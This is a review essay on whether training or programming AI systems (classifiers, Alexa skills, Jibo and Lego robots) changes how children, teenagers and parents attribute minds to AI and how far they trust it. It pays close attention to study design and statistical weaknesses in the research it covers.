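# Does training AI models change how people see AI? Evidence on anthropomorphism, trust and beliefs about catastrophic risk

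## What counts as hands-on experience, and how changes in belief are measured

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human-like mental states, intentions or feelings to something that is not human. People do this with animals, cars and computers, and now have many more opportunities to do it with chatbots. Many educators worry that someone who sees a chatbot as a kind of person may also believe it too easily. One popular remedy is to have people make AI themselves. Children in after-school clubs train small programs to distinguish between types of pictures, and teenagers build chatbots. The hope is that this experience will stop them from treating AI as a person and help them trust it more sensibly. Another question is whether it changes how seriously people take catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction.

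The argument that understanding a program makes it less impressive is about as old as chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program of that name that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum wrote that such programs can dazzle, but that once somebody explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that".

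Weizenbaum also left the best-known story on the other side. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for many months and, as the Open University's *a very brief history ai* retells it, surely knew that it was only a computer program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. More recently, Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, became convinced that a language model under development there was sentient. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) discusses his case. These are two anecdotes, and the secretary had only watched, but they make it hard to assume that being close to a system's development is enough to prevent anthropomorphism.

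Conversation itself may be part of the reason people see minds in chatbots. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months saw an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. When the box swivelled, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. If this response begins that early, knowing how a chatbot works may do little to change it. Building AI programs can also give people new reasons to see a mind in them. Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding smart programs?*, quote a child of seven and a half who reasoned that because a computer "can learn like a person", it could probably think and act like one too.

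### From hearing about AI to training it

The phrase "hands-on" covers activities that expose people to very different amounts of how an AI system works. In increasing order of exposure, these are hearing an explanation, configuring a chatbot, programming an agent with rules, and training a model.

At the lowest level of experience, people get an explanation of AI but build nothing. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of under five minutes on how the systems behind chatbots generate text. Nearly every workshop also includes some explanation, so if a short video changes beliefs as much as four weeks of building, the building did not cause the change.

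Configuring means changing a chatbot's behaviour with written instructions or settings, without changing the underlying model. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) built a classroom tool for this, described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*. Students fill in text fields for the chatbot's name, purpose, personality, tone and rules, and set four sliders, one of them for confidence. The software converts each slider position into written instructions for an existing language model. A low confidence setting produces hedged replies ("I'm not sure, but..."), while a high one produces assertive replies. A separate bar shows the model's confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, so that students can notice the gap between sounding sure and being reliable. Students can spend hours configuring a chatbot and learn a lot about how chatbots behave without seeing how the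 model produces a reply.

When a rule-based program produces something odd, the programmer can find the rule responsible. ELIZA, for example, searched the typed sentence for keywords, each of which had rules for transforming the sentence into a reply. Weizenbaum called the collection of keywords and rules a script. One rule might turn "I am" followed by anything into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Weizenbaum had this kind of program in mind when he wrote about magic crumbling, and his argument fits it better than it fits a trained model, where nobody wrote the rules and the programmer who looks inside finds mostly numbers.

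Training produces those numbers. Google's *Teachable Machine 2.0 makes AI easier for everyone*, which introduces a free web tool for beginners, describes training as teaching a computer to recognise patterns in data and assign new data to categories. A program that does this is called a classifier. For example, one child in Druga and Ko's study made a classifier to tell drawings of unicorns from drawings of narwhals.

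The child first collects examples and gives each a label, "unicorn" or "narwhal". To the computer a drawing is a grid of numbers, one or more for each dot of the image. The model combines these with its own internal numbers, the weights, and arrives at a score for each label. Before training the scores are useless. The training procedure compares them with the child's labels, computes an overall error E, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes E smaller. For a weight w the step is

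w_new = w_old − η × (slope of E with respect to w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. The procedure repeats this over all the examples, many times, until the error stops falling. Many classroom tools save time by starting from a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of pictures, so that the child's examples adjust only the last part of it.

In the prediction step, the child draws something new and the program picks the label with the higher score, without changing its weights. The program also reports a confidence score. In the unicorn example, both of the predictions that Druga and Ko show were right, yet the confidence scores were 0.000036 and 0.00001. (In many classifiers the scores for all labels add up to 1, so with two labels the winner cannot get less than 0.5. These scores must come from some other scale.) A low score gives the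 child a reason to add more drawings and train again. The three lower rungs lack this loop of testing, finding a failure, adding examples and retraining. The loop is the main reason to expect training to have a special effect, because the child sees that the machine's "knowledge" depends on what somebody fed it.

A language model is trained the same way on a vastly larger scale. Each example is a stretch of text and its label is the word that comes next, so the labels come from the text itself. To write a reply, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. (Real systems use pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few hundred letters in a particular style. This changes the model's weights, whereas configuring only adds instructions, so the model returns to its old behaviour when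 someone deletes them.

Real programmes rarely involve only one kind of hands-on experience. The children in Druga and Ko's study trained classifiers, used them in programs they built from visual blocks, and played with two robots and an Alexa speaker. If their beliefs changed, any of these activities could have been the cause.

### Three beliefs, and the questions that measure them

Researchers measure anthropomorphism mostly by asking people how far they attribute mental states to a system. Chen and colleagues asked adults to rate how capable large language models are of each of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and getting hungry, on a scale from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Druga and Ko gave children aged 7 to 12 printed statements, such as "it will remember me" and "it likes me", and asked them to place a sticker nearest to yes, maybe or no.

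Averaging such items can mislead because people judge minds on more than one dimension. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, on 18 mental capacities. They found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. Experience covers 11 capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency covers seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death, while their reluctance to harm it rose with the experience they saw in it.

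Ratings of AI are similarly uneven. Chen and colleagues sorted their 40 items into three groups under a related scheme, and found mean ratings of 4.68 for perceiving and thinking, 2.63 for social and moral emotions, and 1.66 for bodily sensations and the like. A workshop has little room to lower a rating of 1.66. Agency ratings have more room to fall, but it is less clear that a lower rating is better. Alexa can store a name, so a child who answers yes to "Will it remember me?" may be mistakenly attributing a mind to it or correctly describing what the software does. A sticker chart would show the same yes in both cases.

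Trust is the belief that a system will perform well or honestly. Ozturk and colleagues separate it from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself. Teaching aims to make people's trust match the system's trustworthiness, so a fall in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too much to begin with. Survey items about trust measure different things. Druga and Ko included "it tells the truth". Reinecke and colleagues quote a statement from a survey of Alexa users that includes the words "I know how to use it to perform tasks", which is closer to confidence in oneself. Reliance, meaning acting on a system's output, needs a different kind of test, in which researchers give people a wrong answer from the machine and see whether they adopt it.

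Educators have some reason to expect trust and mind attribution to fall together. Reinecke and colleagues cite several studies in which people who saw a voice assistant or chatbot as more human-like also trusted it more. But these studies compare different people, so they don't show that changing one belief in a given person will change the other. The two also don't always go together across age groups. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Hoehl and colleagues in which older children were less prone to anthropomorphise machines than younger ones but more likely to trust the information the machines gave.

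*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical item on beliefs about catastrophe. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". The item concerns loss of control and differs from a question about extinction, because it doesn't specify how many people would be hurt or how likely the outcome is, and the word "may" makes it easy to agree. People can also agree without believing that AI has a mind, just as they can fear a pandemic, which has none.

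### What a change in the answers can show

Much of the research on workshops consists of pre/post studies, in which researchers question the same people before and after the activity, often with no comparison group. Such a study can show that answers changed, in which direction and for how many people, but it cannot establish that the activity caused the change. Interviews alongside it can show what reasons people gave.

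The textbook chapter *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes a study in which two groups of children with language difficulties played slightly different versions of a computer game meant to improve their understanding of sentences. Both groups did clearly better on a comprehension test afterwards, but a third group, who had only their ordinary lessons, improved just as much. The most likely explanation was practice with the test. Marsden and Torgerson (2012), in *Single group, pre- and post-test research designs*, list other possible explanations for such changes, including growing older, outside events, and regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average on a second measurement.

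In a study of AI beliefs, children's answers can change for reasons other than training a model. A child who has already answered "Is it friendly?" may wonder why an adult is asking again and pick another answer. A talking robot may seem less clever in its fourth week in the room because the novelty has worn off. Some children also miss the last session, so the second set of answers comes from a somewhat different group.

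Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. If a teacher spends a month explaining that computers only follow patterns and then asks whether the computer is smart, students can fairly easily tell which answer is expected. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which experimenters deliberately gave participants such cues. On average, answers shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 of a standard deviation, which is small. But the effect varied widely, and the expected range for a new study ran from a shift of 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the problem in experimental economics, reaches the more reassuring conclusion that good design normally solves it. A classroom study in which the instructor also hands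 out the questionnaire falls short of that standard.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 adults to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in their ratings larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the videos. It also removes selection effects, which arise when people who choose to build AI already differ from those who do not. Participants' ratings can still be swayed by a wish to please the researchers, since viewers can often guess what a video is meant to convey.

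If children who train a classifier change their beliefs about AI more than children who do nothing, the cause could be the training, the accompanying lecture or the time spent with the equipment. To isolate the effect of training, the comparison group would need to hear the same explanations and spend the same hours on the same machines, but without training a classifier.

Almost all of these studies ask many questions at once, which makes false alarms more likely. Researchers usually count a result as significant when its p value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed, is below .05. When nothing has changed, a single question therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With five independent questions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The Bonferroni correction brings this chance back under 5 per cent by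 dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of five tests needs a p value below .05 / 5 = .01.

Druga and Ko adopted this threshold for five of their questions. The shift on whether the device would remember the child (p = .004) meets it, but the shift on whether the device was friendly (p = .017) does not, although they report both as significant. Other researchers prefer the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. Under that correction, the second smallest of five p values need only be .02 or less, so the friendliness result would have passed.

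## Children who trained their own classifiers

Druga and Ko's study bears most directly on whether training a model changes children's beliefs about AI. They ran a four-week programme for 52 children, 36 of them boys, at four places in Massachusetts: a bilingual public school where most of the children came from immigrant families, a community centre in a former church, a private school, and a private science centre. They give the age range as 7 to 12, although several children they quote were six.

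In the first session, the children met Amazon's Alexa speaker, a small robotic vehicle called Cozmo, and a social robot called Jibo. Researchers showed them the voice commands and let them play, then encouraged them to program the devices with the manufacturers' apps. The children placed their stickers for the first time only after this, rating each device separately, and rated the same devices again in the last session.

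Between the two rounds, the children used Cognimates, a platform that came out of Druga's master's thesis, *Growing up with AI* (2018), which covered 107 children in four countries. Cognimates builds on Scratch, a language in which children program by fitting visual blocks together (MIT Media Lab, *Kids teach AI a little humanity with Cognimates*). Children train a classifier on one page and, on another, write a program that uses it, so the classifier's mistakes show up in their own games.

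Every child did three projects. In "Make me Happy", they typed at least five funny messages and five serious ones, waited two or three minutes for the model to train, and then sent it new messages. A character on the screen, or one of the robots, looked happy if the model classified the message as funny, and thoughtful if serious. For rock paper scissors, the children gave the computer pictures of hands and played against it through a webcam. When it failed to recognise a gesture, they added pictures of that gesture and trained it again. In the smart home project, they collected different ways of asking for the lights to go on or off, and used the resulting model to control real lamps by voice.

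### How the children tested their models

At first, many of the children's guesses about why a machine did something were social. When Alexa didn't play a song, one explanation was that "she did not listen". Other children reasoned from how their own minds work. An eight-year-old, thinking about a classifier for pictures of trains, said a person would know a train with purple stripes by the way it looks, whatever its colour.

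The children then tried enthusiastically to make the classifiers fail. One group looked for a picture of a puppy that resembled the video-game character Kirby and was also wearing sunglasses. Accidental failures were just as instructive. A nine-year-old whose model mixed up a baseball bat and a baseball guessed that the two "must have looked kinda similar" to it. A seven-year-old typed "doing funny homework" into the message classifier and reasoned that two funny words and one boring word would probably be classified as funny, which is roughly how a simple text classifier weighs words. The children were less sure how many examples a model needs. When a researcher asked how many examples of trains it would take, a six-year-old said 165 million and two older children said at least ten.

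One child, aged six and a half, had thought that computers "once they were invented, knew stuff", and was surprised that somebody had to teach them rock paper scissors. The child's comment suggests that training a classifier corrected this misconception, as one would expect. But researchers also walked around asking the children "why do you think it does that?" and "how would you fix it?", and these questions may have shaped some of the children's reasoning as much as the software did.

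### What changed in their answers

Druga and Ko scored a yes as 1, a maybe as 2 and a no as 3, and compared the two rounds with a Mann–Whitney U test. This test pairs every answer from before the programme with every answer from after it. U is the number of pairs in which the answer from one chosen round scores higher, with ties counting as half. If nothing had changed, U would be about half the number of pairs. The p value gets smaller as U moves further from that value.

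After the programme, the children were more likely to say that a device would not remember them (U = 355, p = .004). They were also less likely to call it friendly (U = 149.5, p = .017), but this result falls short of the corrected significance threshold. Their views on whether the device was smart, understood them or cared about them did not change significantly. The children answered "maybe" more often, which Druga and Ko interpret as a possible sign of more careful thought. It could also reflect boredom, since the researchers cut the game from eight questions to five at some sites because the children had become impatient.

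The researchers explain the change as a shift in where children see agency, from the device to the people who program it. A child who has seen how much a classifier depends on its examples may apply the same reasoning to Alexa or Jibo and conclude that if the device seems nice, a person made it seem that way. Several children said nearly this. One seven-year-old said that a robot looks as if it has feelings but might not, because "you can make him, like, sad, happy, surprised, bored".

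The interviews support this account better than the stickers do. Even children who still called a device friendly, or still expected it to remember them, explained that someone had programmed it to be that way. Their reasoning may have changed completely while their sticker stayed on yes. A no can also mislead. One eight-year-old said that a robot has lots of things programmed into it and so "doesn't have to remember them", whereas humans do. This child had learned something about programming, but answered no out of a rather high opinion of what the robot already knows. The study's firmest statistical result concerns this question, where a no is hard to read as either more sceptical or more accurate.

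Thinking about the programmer can also give a child a reason to trust the robot more. Another eight-year-old believed that Jibo was "programmed to always tell the truth".

The interviews also don't show whether training mattered more than programming. When Druga and Ko sorted the children's later explanations by theme, they found references to programming at all four sites but references to training at only two. The shift of agency may therefore come mainly from writing programs, which children have done in Scratch for years without any machine learning.

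Druga and Ko write that the children's conceptions were "still anthropomorphizing, but often less trusting in machine intelligence", and that the shifts did not occur in every child or always go in the same direction. The evidence for lower trust comes mostly from what the children said in discussion, because their answers to questions about whether the devices were smart and understood them did not change significantly.

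### Whether training caused the change

The statistics have problems beyond the friendliness threshold. A Mann–Whitney test is meant for two separate groups, but here the same children gave both sets of answers. This mistake alone probably didn't produce the result, because a child's two answers tend to be similar, and ignoring that usually makes a real change harder to detect. It would be more worrying if each child's ratings of Alexa, Cozmo and Jibo went into the test as three separate answers, because they would not be independent and the p values would be too low.

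Some children also missed the last session, and snow cancelled it at the public school, where the researchers later held only interviews and a discussion. Druga and Ko had chosen their sites for diversity, so they lost the before-and-after comparison for an important part of their sample. At the other sites, absences could produce a change in an unpaired test even if no child changed their mind. For example, if 20 of 30 children call a robot friendly at the start, ten of those 20 miss the last session, and everyone else repeats their earlier answer, the share saying yes falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

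By the first round, the children had already played with the devices and had the chance to program them. The change therefore reflects whatever happened over the following weeks, including getting used to the robots, and can't be the difference between knowing nothing about programming and knowing something.

Using AI may be enough to change some answers. *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024) describes children who used, but did not train, AI systems that generate text and pictures. The share who believed that AI has feelings such as happiness or sadness fell from 47 to 33 per cent, while the share who thought it could feel pain changed little, from 13 to 17 per cent. Like Druga and Ko's study, this one had no comparison group, but Druga and Ko would need one to show that training has an effect beyond that of using AI.

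Spektor-Precel and Mioduser (2015), in *5-7 Year Old Children's Conceptions of Behaving Artifacts*, randomly assigned 24 children either to program a Lego robot or to watch one that the experimenter had programmed out of their sight. Both groups changed between the before and after tests, including in their understanding that a robot can act by itself in response to its surroundings. A closer look at four of the children suggested that building the robot's behaviour helped them explain it. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups, and the children who programmed wrote rules rather than training a model. Still, because the children who only watched also changed, the changes seen during a robotics course may not all come from building.

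Briefly driving a robot seems to have even less effect. In *How smart are the smart toys?* (Druga, Williams and colleagues, 2018), children aged 4 to 10 and their parents rated the intelligence of mice and robots in videos of a maze. Half of the participants drove a robot through a similar maze before the ratings, seeing through its camera, and the other half did so afterwards. The order made no difference to their answers.

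The children in Druga and Ko's study rated Alexa, Cozmo and Jibo, not the classifiers they had made. Those ratings are more interesting to a teacher, who wants to change how children see the machines they meet at home, but what children learn from making a model may not carry over to a commercial product. *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) describes work by Levy and Mioduser in which kindergarten children gave technical explanations of robots they had programmed, then went back to psychological language for robots they had not.

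In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, Levy and Mioduser (2007) studied six children over five sessions as they learned to program a Lego robot. When the robot followed one simple rule, such as moving forward when it sensed light, most of the children explained what it did by talking about sensors and the computer. When the task became harder, most switched to talking about what the robot wanted or was trying to do. With more programming experience, they moved back towards technical explanations or mixed the two. Modern AI behaves in far more complicated ways than a Lego robot, so if complexity leads children to talk about wants, training a small classifier may not prepare them well for a chatbot.

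### Programmability and age

To support their explanation, Druga and Ko cite Scaife and van Duuren's 1990s research on children's ideas about robots and computers as evidence that seeing a machine as programmable can lead children to attribute more of its intelligence to the programmer. But the best-known of these studies compared age groups and involved no programming. *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that Scaife and van Duuren asked adults and children aged five and over whether various objects had a brain or "a sort of brain". About half of the five-year-olds said that a robot did, and a fifth said that a computer did. By seven, children said so of both almost as often as adults did. According to Levy and Mioduser, children in the same line of research also wrote stories in which computers and robots, but not bicycles, had thoughts and a will of their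 own.

Older children understand more about programs, and in these studies they also credited machines with more thinking. This need not be an error, since "a sort of brain" is a reasonable description of a processor. But it does show that understanding that a machine is programmable doesn't necessarily lead children to see less of a mind in it.

Bernstein's own results are consistent with this. Among 60 children aged 4 to 7 at a museum in Pittsburgh, those with more exposure to robots attributed more intelligence to them and were less inclined to link intelligence to being alive. Knowing that people made the robots evidently did not stop these children from thinking they were alive, since more than 95 per cent of those who called the robots alive also said that they came from a factory.

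Williams and colleagues tested PopBots, a system that lets preschool-age children train a robot, with 80 children aged 4 to 6 in five Boston-area classrooms. The children built Lego robots around a smartphone and did three activities of 10 to 15 minutes each. They entered the rules of rock paper scissors, sorted foods into healthy and unhealthy, and had the robot rework a tune. In the food activity, they trained a small classifier. The robot compared a new food with the ones the child had sorted, and might say that bananas were a lot like corn, so they were probably healthy too.

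The children's median score on questions about what they had learned was 70 per cent. One question asked where the robot would put chocolate if it had only been shown strawberries and tomatoes, both in the good group. The right answer is the good group, because the robot had no examples of any other group.

The children's views of robots also changed, though hardly towards seeing them as machines. More of them thought that robots resemble adults more than children (p = .001). Some stopped believing that robots always follow the rules (p = .039), perhaps because the robot had seemed creative with their tunes. This second result is weak because the study tested five questions. Overall, fewer children stayed neutral.

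The children's views afterwards differed greatly by age. Among those aged 4 to 5, 80 per cent said that robots were more like toys than people, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 5 to 6. Yet more than half of the younger children also thought robots were smarter than they were, compared with 16 per cent of the older group.

The children who understood the lessons best were also the most likely to see robots as more like people than toys. In the highest-scoring quarter, 73 per cent said robots were more like people, while 53 per cent of the lowest-scoring quarter said they were more like toys. This doesn't show that understanding AI causes anthropomorphism. Children who are good at imagining another mind may do better on questions about what a robot "thinks", and may also be readier to see the robot as someone. The design also encouraged children to see the robot as a person, because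 the PopBots robot talked to them and explained its reasoning in the first person. A silent classifier on a screen might leave a different impression. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that children who understand how a machine learns will stop seeing it as a person.

### Later evidence

Later work has not settled whether the drop that Druga and Ko reported is real. No one seems to have repeated their study with a comparison group. Teenagers who programmed Alexa showed a rise instead of a drop. When young people configured chatbots in a study by Ozturk and colleagues, scores on the single anthropomorphism question rose slightly in both age groups, though not significantly.

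*Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues, 2024) adds support for the idea that children who train models learn to expect mistakes. The researchers asked ten children aged 8 to 13, who had already trained image classifiers in two sessions, to design a trainable machine for a problem of their own. Most of the children expected their machine to make errors and planned for them, usually by adding examples or retraining. The researchers did not measure beliefs before the training, so the children may already have expected errors. A few children still wanted intelligent agents or social robots that would act on their own, and this was especially common among those who imagined a machine they would not have to train.

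## Teenagers and parents who programmed Alexa

The children in Druga and Ko's study became, if anything, more sceptical of the devices they rated. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) did not find the same in older students who spent a week programming Alexa. The students rated how intelligent, friendly, alive and human-like Alexa was, and how close they felt to it. None of these ratings fell significantly, and two rose. The researchers had expected all of them to fall because the students would understand the logic behind Alexa.

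The 47 students were aged 11 to 18, with an average age of nearly 15. Their teachers worked at American schools with many low-income families and had answered a call from Amazon's education programme. Each teacher recruited five or six students. The workshops ran over Zoom for two and a half hours a day on five consecutive days. Twelve students took part in one week and 35 in another.

### How much of the work was training

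The students used MIT App Inventor, a tool for building phone apps out of visual blocks, with an extension for making Alexa voice apps, which Amazon calls "skills". *Teaching Tech to Talk* (Van Brummelen, Heng and Tabunshchyk, 2020) describes the lessons. On the first day, the students made a chatbot that answered "Howdy" if someone typed exactly "Hello", and "I don't understand" to anything else. They then added more phrases by hand, which gave them an idea of how much work it is to write a rule for everything a person might say.

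Over the next three days, they followed tutorials to build one skill that responded to greetings, one that multiplied numbers and one that read out text from a phone app. They also heard lectures on machine learning, discussed the ethics of AI and tried out a text generator. On the last day they worked on their own projects, including an app to help people learn sign language and another to diagnose illnesses.

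Only one step resembled training a model. To make a skill recognise a greeting, a student listed a few examples in a block, such as "hello" and "hi". App Inventor sent the list to Amazon, whose software had already learned a lot about language and could tell that "howdy" belonged with the others. The learning from these labelled examples happened on Amazon's side, where the students couldn't see it. The students wrote Alexa's replies themselves, as rules. The workshop was mainly a programming course, with lectures about training.

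Many students did not grasp that Alexa was generalising from their examples. When the researchers asked whether a skill would recognise a phrase similar but not identical to its examples, half of the answers were no, most often because the phrase didn't match exactly. Alexa doesn't need an exact match, unlike the "Howdy" chatbot.

### The two ratings that rose

The students rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "Alexa is intelligent" and "Alexa is alive", from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). For an eighth question, they chose from a series of increasingly overlapping pairs of circles, with one circle representing the student and the other Alexa. Psychologists designed the circle scale to measure how close people feel to each other.

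The students' average rating of Alexa's intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0 after the programming, and closeness rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Van Brummelen and colleagues report p = .003 for both changes and found no significant change in whether students thought Alexa was friendly, alive, safe, trustworthy, human-like or smarter than they were. Before the programming, they had already rated Alexa 6.1 for being smarter than they were and 5.3 for trustworthiness, but only 2.9 for being alive.

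Both results pass the Bonferroni threshold for eight questions (.05 / 8 = .00625), but by a smaller margin than it appears from the published p values. Those values match a one-sided test, which counts only changes in a direction chosen beforehand, and the researchers had predicted the opposite of what they found. The reported test statistics (2.78 for intelligence and 2.75 for closeness) correspond to two-sided p values of about .0054 and .0060.

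The changes were also small. A rise of 0.4 in the intelligence rating is equivalent to two in five students moving up one point while the rest didn't change their rating. With 45 students answering before and only 38 afterwards, the sample was too small to detect a slight shift, so programming may have affected the six ratings that showed no change.

Students can rate Alexa as more intelligent without anthropomorphizing it. When they described AI in their own words after the workshop, they used "program", "learn" and "information" more often and compared AI to a human less often. Some may have given Alexa a higher rating because they thought it was impressive engineering. The closeness rating is harder to explain this way, but a student might have chosen circles that overlapped more because Alexa had become familiar.

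### Why the ratings may have risen

Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that the students discovered how complicated Alexa is and thought more highly of it as a result. This is plausible for a commercial voice assistant, which does far more than a classifier a child has trained on a few drawings. They also suggest that the students felt closer to Alexa because it at first seemed to act independently and later seemed to depend on their work.

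Pride could have had a similar effect. By the end of the week, Alexa was running programs that the students had written, so a student who praised Alexa was partly praising their own project. The students' answers about what would happen if millions of people used their projects hint at this. In the curriculum paper, 57 per cent of the points they raised were positive effects and 37 per cent were negative, and the researchers mention a possible bias towards seeing the good in one's own technology.

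The students also used Alexa for a week. They talked to it freely on the first day and answered the first questionnaire at the start of the second, so the "before" ratings already reflect some contact. Amazon gave Alexa a personality that encourages people to like it. If someone asks for its favourite colour, for example, it may say that it likes ultraviolet because "it glows with everything". The 12 students in the first week also received a free Echo Dot, Amazon's small smart speaker. Gratitude for the gift might have raised their ratings, but not those of the other 35, and the published averages combine the two groups. Amazon's education programme also helped pay for the study, which may have made some students reluctant to criticise Alexa.

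There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed. The most useful comparison would have been a group that used Alexa for the same number of hours without programming it.

*Creating Your Own Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agents Using Convo* (Zhu, 2021) reports the opposite result on intelligence, from the same university. Fifteen middle-school students typed example phrases into Convo, a system for making conversational agents, pressed a button marked "Train!" and then tested what their agent understood. After three two-hour sessions, they tended to rate conversational agents as less intelligent than before. Perhaps pressing the button and seeing the result made the agent's learning more visible than it was with Alexa. Convo may also have been less impressive than a finished Amazon product, and with 15 students the difference could be chance.

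### Families in eight countries

The Alexa researchers next ran a shorter workshop for children and their parents. *Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) and *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2023) report results from the same 49 people. The children were 11 to 17 years old. On the first day, the families programmed Alexa to answer questions about carbon footprints. On the second, they heard talks about how technology affects society and discussed how it could help with problems such as sustainability. Participants filled in questionnaires before the programming, after it and at the end of the second day, but only 35 completed the last one.

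Participants came to see Alexa as somewhat more of a friend and less of a co-worker. The average rating moved from 3.58 to 3.24 (p = .039) on a scale where lower numbers mean more like a friend. If this scale ran from 1 to 5, like others in the study, participants still rated Alexa slightly closer to a co-worker at the end. The comparison spans both days, so the talks and discussions could have caused the shift as easily as the programming.

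Other ratings changed only in some groups. Participants from Western countries thought Alexa less competent after programming it. Their average rose from 2.43 to 2.95 (p = .030), on a scale where higher numbers mean less competent. The researchers counted the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore as Western, and more than half of this group were American. After programming Alexa, the other participants, most of them Indonesian, rated it more competent than the Western group did (2.11 against 3.00, p = .004).

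The researchers had originally expected a drop like the Western group's among the American teenagers, but those teenagers' ratings of Alexa's intelligence rose. "Competent" and "intelligent" are different words, and the second workshop was shorter and included parents, so both results can be true. But they make it risky to conclude from either study that programming Alexa generally raises or lowers people's opinion of its abilities.

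Children rated Alexa as more human-like than parents did, and programming it barely changed either group's view. The children's average rating rose from 2.74 to 2.79 and the parents' from 2.11 to 2.13, on a scale where higher means more human-like. People who had learned about AI before the workshop rated Alexa as more human-like than people who had not (2.84 vs. 2.05, p = .006). Age may account for some of this difference, because among the non-Western participants the children had learned more about AI than their parents.

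### What changed people's trust

In 24 per cent of the written answers, participants said that the programming had changed how much they trusted conversational agents. The most common reason was learning where agents get their information, such as the internet or data that people supply. This makes sense, since someone who knows that an answer comes from a website can ask whether the website is reliable. Others mentioned learning how agents are programmed. Van Brummelen and colleagues do not say how many came to trust agents more and how many less. When participants explained their trust or distrust, they mostly gave reasons for distrust, both before the programming (72 per cent) and after it (64 per cent).

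Yet participants rated Alexa, Google and newspapers as more trustworthy sources of correct information than their own parents and friends. The researchers think this may be over-trust, but Google probably is a better source than a friend for many factual questions.

People who had never learned about AI trusted conversational agents more after programming one. Their average moved from 2.88 to 2.47 (p = .038) on a scale from 1, "always right", to 5, "always wrong". This finding conflicts most with the hope that building an agent makes newcomers more cautious, but it rests on very few people. The published figures are consistent with only five of 17 participants changing their answer, all towards greater trust. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all five would move the same way about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵ = .0625), so by this exact calculation the result is not statistically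 significant.

The number of comparisons is a wider problem. The researchers divided participants by country, generation, gender, programming experience, AI experience, language and the number of agents they had used, and tested several questions within these groups on up to three occasions. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Even 40 independent tests would have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive at the .05 level. The shift towards friendship and most of these subgroup results are best treated as ideas for another study.

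### Building a robot's skills or discussing its effects

DiPaola (2021), in *How does my robot know who I am?*, compared programming a robot with learning about robots' effects on society, and controlled for contact with the robot. Seventy-five children aged 9 to 11 each had Jibo, the social robot that Druga and Ko also used, at home for about two months. Eighteen took no class. The others formed three groups of 19 and took six weekly 90-minute classes. One group learned to program Jibo, one learned about social robots and their effects on society, and one did a mixture of both.

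The programmers arranged blocks that made Jibo speak, listen for particular words, and move. One child had Jibo tell a story about a monkey who needed help, and another made a guessing game. The class on social effects covered how robots see, hold conversations, collect data and recognise emotions, and discussed the possible harms of each. For example, children watched a video about face recognition that works badly for women with dark skin, and debated which data a robot should collect. The programming class involved no model training, but the class on social effects included one exercise in training an image classifier, in which children taught Google's Teachable Machine to tell a raised hand from a lowered one.

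At the end, the children who had taken the class on social effects, with or without programming, rated Jibo as less trustworthy than the other children did (p = .028). Programming made no significant difference. DiPaola had predicted the lower trust, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the result comes from a single question asked once, so it shows a difference between groups, not a fall over time. It also does not meet the Bonferroni threshold of .0083 for the six ratings of Jibo that DiPaola compared. Assignment was not fully random, because children whose timetable didn't fit, or who preferred not to attend, went into the group without a class. The class combined ethical discussion with training a classifier, so either could have lowered trust, although the discussions took far more time. Van Brummelen and colleagues also cite research in which children trusted robots less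 after merely learning that robots are programmed.

None of the classes changed how human-like, alive or intelligent the children found Jibo. But the average score on a quiz about what Jibo can do rose by more than a point in every group that took a class and stayed level in the group that did not. All the children used gendered pronouns for Jibo in their final interviews. One of the programmers, frustrated by bugs, called it a rebellious teenager.

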